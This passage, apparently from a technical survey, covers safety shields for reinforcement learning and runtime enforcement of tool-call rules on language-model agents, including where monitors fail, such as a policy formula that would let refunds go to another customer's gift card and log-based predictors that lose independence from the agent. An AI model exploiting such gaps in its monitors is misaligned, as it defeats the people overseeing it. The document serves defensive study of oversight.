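The car can also go over the edge when it brakes exactly as modelled, because the specification assumes that the edge stays where it is. If a cell of rock breaks off during the first braking step, the car is at $(1,2)$ instead of $(2,2)$ and goes over one step later.

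A sensor that adds one cell to every distance causes a different kind of failure. When the car is at $(6,2)$, the shield receives $(7,2)$ and permits accelerating, which takes the car to the losing state $(3,3)$.

| Fault | States the controller expects or receives | States of the real car | Do the measurements contradict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice disables the brakes for one step | $(4,3)$, $(2,2)$, $(1,1)$ | $(4,3)$, $(1,3)$, over the edge | yes, at $(1,3)$ |
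| One cell of the edge breaks off | $(4,3)$, $(2,2)$, $(1,1)$ | $(4,3)$, $(1,2)$, over the edge | yes, at $(1,2)$ |
| The sensor adds one cell | $(7,2)$, $(4,3)$, $(2,2)$, $(1,1)$ | $(6,2)$, $(3,3)$, $(1,2)$, over the edge | no |

A monitor can detect the ice and the broken edge, though too late in these examples. It cannot detect the sensor fault, because the reported run is consistent with the car's mechanics and satisfies the safety property.

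If the designer knows the sensor is wrong by at most one cell, the shield can require an action to be safe from every position the reading allows. A reading of 7 may mean 6, so the shield blocks the acceleration. This works for the car because braking is the safest action from every position. A robot that cannot tell whether an obstacle is on its left or its right may have no action that is safe in both cases.

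Learned classifiers rarely come with such a bound. At ten frames per second, a classifier that labels 99.9 per cent of camera frames correctly still mislabels one about every 100 seconds, and the error can be of any size. Someone who can alter the image may also be able to cause an error on purpose. The proofs of Georgescu and colleagues start from a labelling function that turns the environment's state into facts such as "high water". If that function is wrong, the shield works from the wrong state. The remedies that follow deal with wrong dynamics and violated assumptions, but they all need the correct state.

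### Planning against a range of probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) constructs shields for Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities. The paper models these as robust Markov decision processes, which give a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states for each state $s$ and action $a$. An imagined adversary picks a distribution from this set at every step. The shield must keep the probability of ever violating a safety property below a limit $p$, whatever the adversary picks.

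A program first computes $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the risk from $s$ if the controller acts as safely as possible and the adversary as harmfully as possible. States in which a violation has occurred have $\beta = 1$. During operation the shield keeps a risk budget $y$, which starts at $p$. Along with each action, the learner assigns every possible next state $s'$ a budget $v(s')$ between $\beta(s')$ and 1. The shield permits the action if

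$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \;\le\; y .$$

The budget assigned to the state that occurs then becomes the new $y$. If the learner chooses at random among several actions, the shield averages the left-hand side over them. The expected budget therefore never rises, even against the worst adversary. Since the budget must equal 1 once a violation has happened, the probability of a violation is at most $p$.

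These budgets avoid the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues, in which a shield has no information about what the policy would have done if the lift had stopped at the other floor. The learner must now divide the budget of 0.5 before the lift moves. It can assign 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, which permits the fatal short route only on the first floor. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each floor and take the short route half the time.

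Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the limit for every policy. If $\beta$ is exact, every safe policy also has a counterpart under the shield that earns almost the same reward. When the shield works on a simplified model, the second result requires the simplified history to determine the real one.

### What the samples cost

The sets $\mathcal P(s,a)$ come from data. If 50 of 100 observed rides end on the first floor, the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.398 to 0.602 for the probability of arriving there. A robot that takes the short route only on the first floor must allow for the upper value, 0.602, so it may assign that floor a budget of at most $0.5/0.602 \approx 0.83$. If the lift is fair, the robot runs a risk of only 0.415, although 0.5 would be acceptable. After 10,000 rides, half of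 them to the first floor, the permitted budget rises to 0.98.

A larger model needs many ranges, and all of them must be correct at once. If there are $\psi$ ranges and each is wrong with probability at most $\tau$, all are correct with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$. One test environment is a grid of 225 cells with five actions. If nobody knows which transitions exist, $\psi = 225^2 \cdot 5 = 253{,}125$, so an overall confidence of 95 per cent requires $\tau \approx 2 \cdot 10^{-7}$.

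No number of samples can prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has probability at least $p_{\min}$. For example, if $p_{\min} = 0.02$ and the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed transitions add up to 0.985, at most 0.015 remains, which is too little for another transition.

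The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. For the grid, 20,000 samples each meant 22.5 million simulated moves. In a version of Pac-Man with unreliable controls, small samples gave such wide ranges that no shield could meet the safety requirement. Wherever a robust shield existed, the measured safety met the requirement. Its rewards were low when data were scarce and approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as the samples grew. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but repeatedly missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

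These safety measurements come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. One specification, with a required safety level of 99 per cent, was that the robot reach a medic within ten steps of stepping on a bomb and stay there for another step. A policy that failed in one episode out of twenty would still have about a one in ten chance of passing all 45 episodes. The tests are therefore too few to establish 99 per cent safety, and the support for that figure comes from the theorem.

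The method also needs samples of every action in every state of the safety model, including actions that end in an accident. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take these samples from a simulator. A physical robot could hardly collect them. If the robot's simulator has the wrong probabilities, the ranges will settle around the wrong values.

### Rewriting a specification after a violation

Better probability estimates do not help when a logical assumption turns out to be false. The two rules for the mine pump of Georgescu and colleagues are compatible only under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together:

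$$G(\textit{highwater} \rightarrow X\,\textit{pump}), \qquad G(\textit{methane} \rightarrow X\,\neg\textit{pump}).$$

One day both occur at once, so the pump would have to be both on and off at the next step.

1. A checker compares the run with the assumptions, detects the violation and pauses the learned controller.
2. A program for inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples, receives the recorded run as an example that the new assumptions must allow. The simplest solution is to drop the assumption.
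3. A synthesis tool tests whether the two rules are still realizable. They are not, and the tool returns a strategy with which the environment wins, namely to produce water and methane together.
4. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the rules. The first becomes $G(\textit{highwater} \wedge \neg\textit{methane} \rightarrow X\,\textit{pump})$, so the pump stays off when there is methane.
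5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield, and the controller resumes.

Weakening the methane rule instead would also have removed the conflict, but Georgescu and colleagues keep the rule because running the pump when methane is present can cause an explosion. The two formulas do not encode this priority, so a designer has to supply it.

The controllers were trained in a mine where the assumption held and tested in one where it sometimes failed. The table gives the test results, with success measured against the repaired rules.

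| Controller | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed strategy from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Deep Q-network, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Deep Q-network, original rules, no shield when they conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Deep Q-network, repaired shield | −765 | 100% |

The repaired shield earns only a little less reward than the shield that gives way in a conflict, and it does much better than the fixed strategy. Two learning methods that rely on their training objective to satisfy the rules succeeded in only about 1 per cent of test runs in the original mine.

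The checker can detect only violations that show after finitely many steps. The guarantee that high water always recedes eventually requires the assumption that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. No finite run can violate this assumption, so the checker can at most warn that a long time has passed without two consecutive methane-free steps.

### Rescue goals that exceed the oxygen supply

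The second experiment of Georgescu and colleagues uses a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest. The submarine must never run out of oxygen and must keep rescuing divers at four depths. It rises or sinks by 4 units of depth per step. Its tank holds 64 units of oxygen and normally loses one per step under water. In the test, the tank begins to lose two units per step once the oxygen level reaches 48, and according to the specification the rate never returns to normal.

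The repair program removed the assumption that had ruled out the faster rate. This made the goals unrealizable, so the program also removed the rescue goals for the two greatest depths. Calculating a return trip shows why.

| Depth of the diver | Steps there and back | Oxygen at the normal rate | Oxygen at the double rate | Rescue goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 | kept |
| 44 | 22 | 22 | 44 | kept |
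| 68 | 34 | 34 | 68 | removed |
| 92 | 46 | 46 | 92 | removed |

With the original shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode. With the adaptive shield it never did, and it earned an average reward of 59, compared with 225 under the normal oxygen rate. A shield with the correct oxygen model from the start earned 76, but the difference may be due to chance, given five training runs and standard errors of 14 and 20. The two methods without a shield also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but their policies were so cautious that they earned only 20 and 22. Success in this experiment depends only on oxygen, not on rescues.

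A repair can also come too late. Surfacing from the greatest depth takes 23 steps, which use 46 units of oxygen at the double rate, so a submarine with 48 units left can always surface in time. If the faster rate began at 30 units, a submarine at depth 92 would run out of oxygen before surfacing, even though the original shield had allowed it to be at that depth. Georgescu and colleagues infer from their soundness theorem that the repaired winning region contains the current state. In this case, that could be true only if the repair also dropped the oxygen rule.

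### A proof with adjustable bounds

If the designer knows the form of the dynamics but not the exact numbers, a shield can start with cautious bounds and tighten them as measurements come in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The driver commands an acceleration $u$ of at least $-B$, but the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where the constants $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield knows only a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$. Full braking therefore slows the train at a rate of at least $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$, and the invariant for position $x$ and speed $v$ is

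$$\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)} \le e .$$

The shield permits a command if, after one control cycle, the train could still stop in time under the same worst-case braking. Otherwise it applies the brakes fully.

The designer proves the shield correct before operation, with the bounds as symbols instead of numbers. The proof has to show that the invariant implies safety, that the controller and the train's motion preserve the invariant, and that a permitted action always exists. It then holds for all values of the bounds, as long as the bounds are true. The values can also be changed during operation if tightening a bound can only enlarge the set of states that satisfy the invariant.

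A train travelling at 20 metres per second with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it needs only 250. A train that satisfied the invariant with the old bounds still satisfies it with the new ones, so the same proof applies from its present state onwards and doesn't have to be redone while the train is moving.

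The new bounds must also be true, although the measurements are noisy. In another version of the example, the track has an unknown slope that adds an acceleration $f(x)$, which changes by at most $k$ per metre. A measurement $\omega_i$ at position $x_i$ has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ add up to 1, then, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

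$$f(x) \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k\,|x - x_i|\big) + \sigma z_\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z_\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, a single measurement needs a noise margin of 0.56, while 25 equally weighted ones need only 0.11. But distant measurements increase the term with $k$, so the best weights depend on where the train has been. A learned policy may choose them, since the bound holds for any weights chosen without knowledge of the measured values. A policy that knew the values could keep only the most favourable ones, and the probability statement would no longer hold. For the same reason, the program never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle.

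Each update subtracts its $\varepsilon$ from a total budget. A budget of $10^{-6}$ allows 100 updates at $10^{-8}$ each. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the shield keeps using them. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget. The risk does not accumulate with time because the train takes on new risk only when it accepts a new bound.

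All of this requires that some constant values of $\theta$ and $\varphi$ describe the real train. The program only tightens the bounds on these values. If rain makes the rails slippery after the train has measured its brakes on a dry day, the old bound is false and the train cannot make the stop that the invariant is meant to guarantee. If a quantity varies along the track, the designer can include that variation in the model. In the slope example, the shield loosens its stored bound as the train moves away from the place where the bound was valid.

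### Agents that act by calling tools

Nobody has a model of this kind for a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. No abstraction lists what a customer may write or what the language model may do in reply. But the sequence of tool calls is completely observable, and a program can check each call before it runs.

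*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that does this. One of its rules for an online shop requires the agent to identify a customer before looking up the customer's order. In LTL this is a safety property, $G(\textit{lookup} \rightarrow \textit{identified})$, where *identified* is a bit that records an earlier successful check. Agent-C's own rule language can also compare the arguments of calls and consult the shop's records, here to check that the order belongs to the identified customer.

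When the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses an SMT solver to check whether the rules can still hold. If they cannot, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It can discard just the faulty part if the model's internal probabilities are accessible, but otherwise it must repeat the whole request. After a limited number of failures, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error message.

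Kamath and colleagues tested the system on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. They measured utility as the share of tasks the agent completed while obeying the rules.

| Model | Conformance without / with Agent-C | Utility without / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% / 100% | 71.8% / 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% / 100% | 66.1% / 70.6% |

Open-weight models conformed in 38 per cent of cases on average without protection, in 74 and 82 per cent with two earlier protection systems, and in every case with Agent-C. Full conformance is expected by design, since a call that fails the test never runs. The utility figures are more informative because they show that the blocked agents usually found a permitted way to finish the task.

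### Which guarantees survive without a model

An agent that makes no call cannot break the rule about looking up orders, so the program can always safely refuse a call. It therefore needs no winning region and never has to plan ahead to enforce the rule. Like a shield for reinforcement learning, the program enforces such a rule however the model chooses its actions, even if a customer has manipulated the model.

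Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce. Agent-C can express the rule that an agent must close every file it opens, but it cannot make the model close them. If the model tries to end the session while a file is open, the session ends with an error status.

The solver's test in Agent-C is also weaker than a safety game, because it checks that some acceptable continuation exists but not that the agent can bring it about. For example, an agent might be required to unlock every account it locks, but allowed to unlock one only after a manager has approved. When the agent tries to lock an account, the solver finds a continuation in which the manager approves and both rules are satisfied, even though the manager may refuse. A safety game treats the manager's decision as part of the environment, so a shield would not permit the agent to lock the account before the approval had arrived.

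Correct enforcement also requires a formula that expresses the intended rule. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Kamath and colleagues' printed formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so a refund to someone else's gift card would pass unless the refund tool itself blocked it. They also report that language models can translate written policies into such formulas. This saves work but makes it more important for a person to check the formulas against the policy.

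Another approach is to predict violations from earlier sessions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites ProbGuard, a monitor that does this. The simplest predictive monitor would count how often each kind of step follows another in the logs and use these frequencies to compute the probability that the current session will end in a violation. It could then intervene before any call breaks a rule.

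Shielding relies on being independent of the controller, and a prediction based on frequencies in an agent's logs loses that independence. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learns how the environment responds to each action, so its guarantee holds for every policy. Log frequencies also depend on which actions the agent tends to choose. A new version of the agent's underlying model, or an unusually phrased customer request, can change those tendencies and make the estimate wrong. Even if nothing changes, 1,000 sessions without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 0.3 per cent, or 300 violations a day in a service with 100,000 daily sessions.
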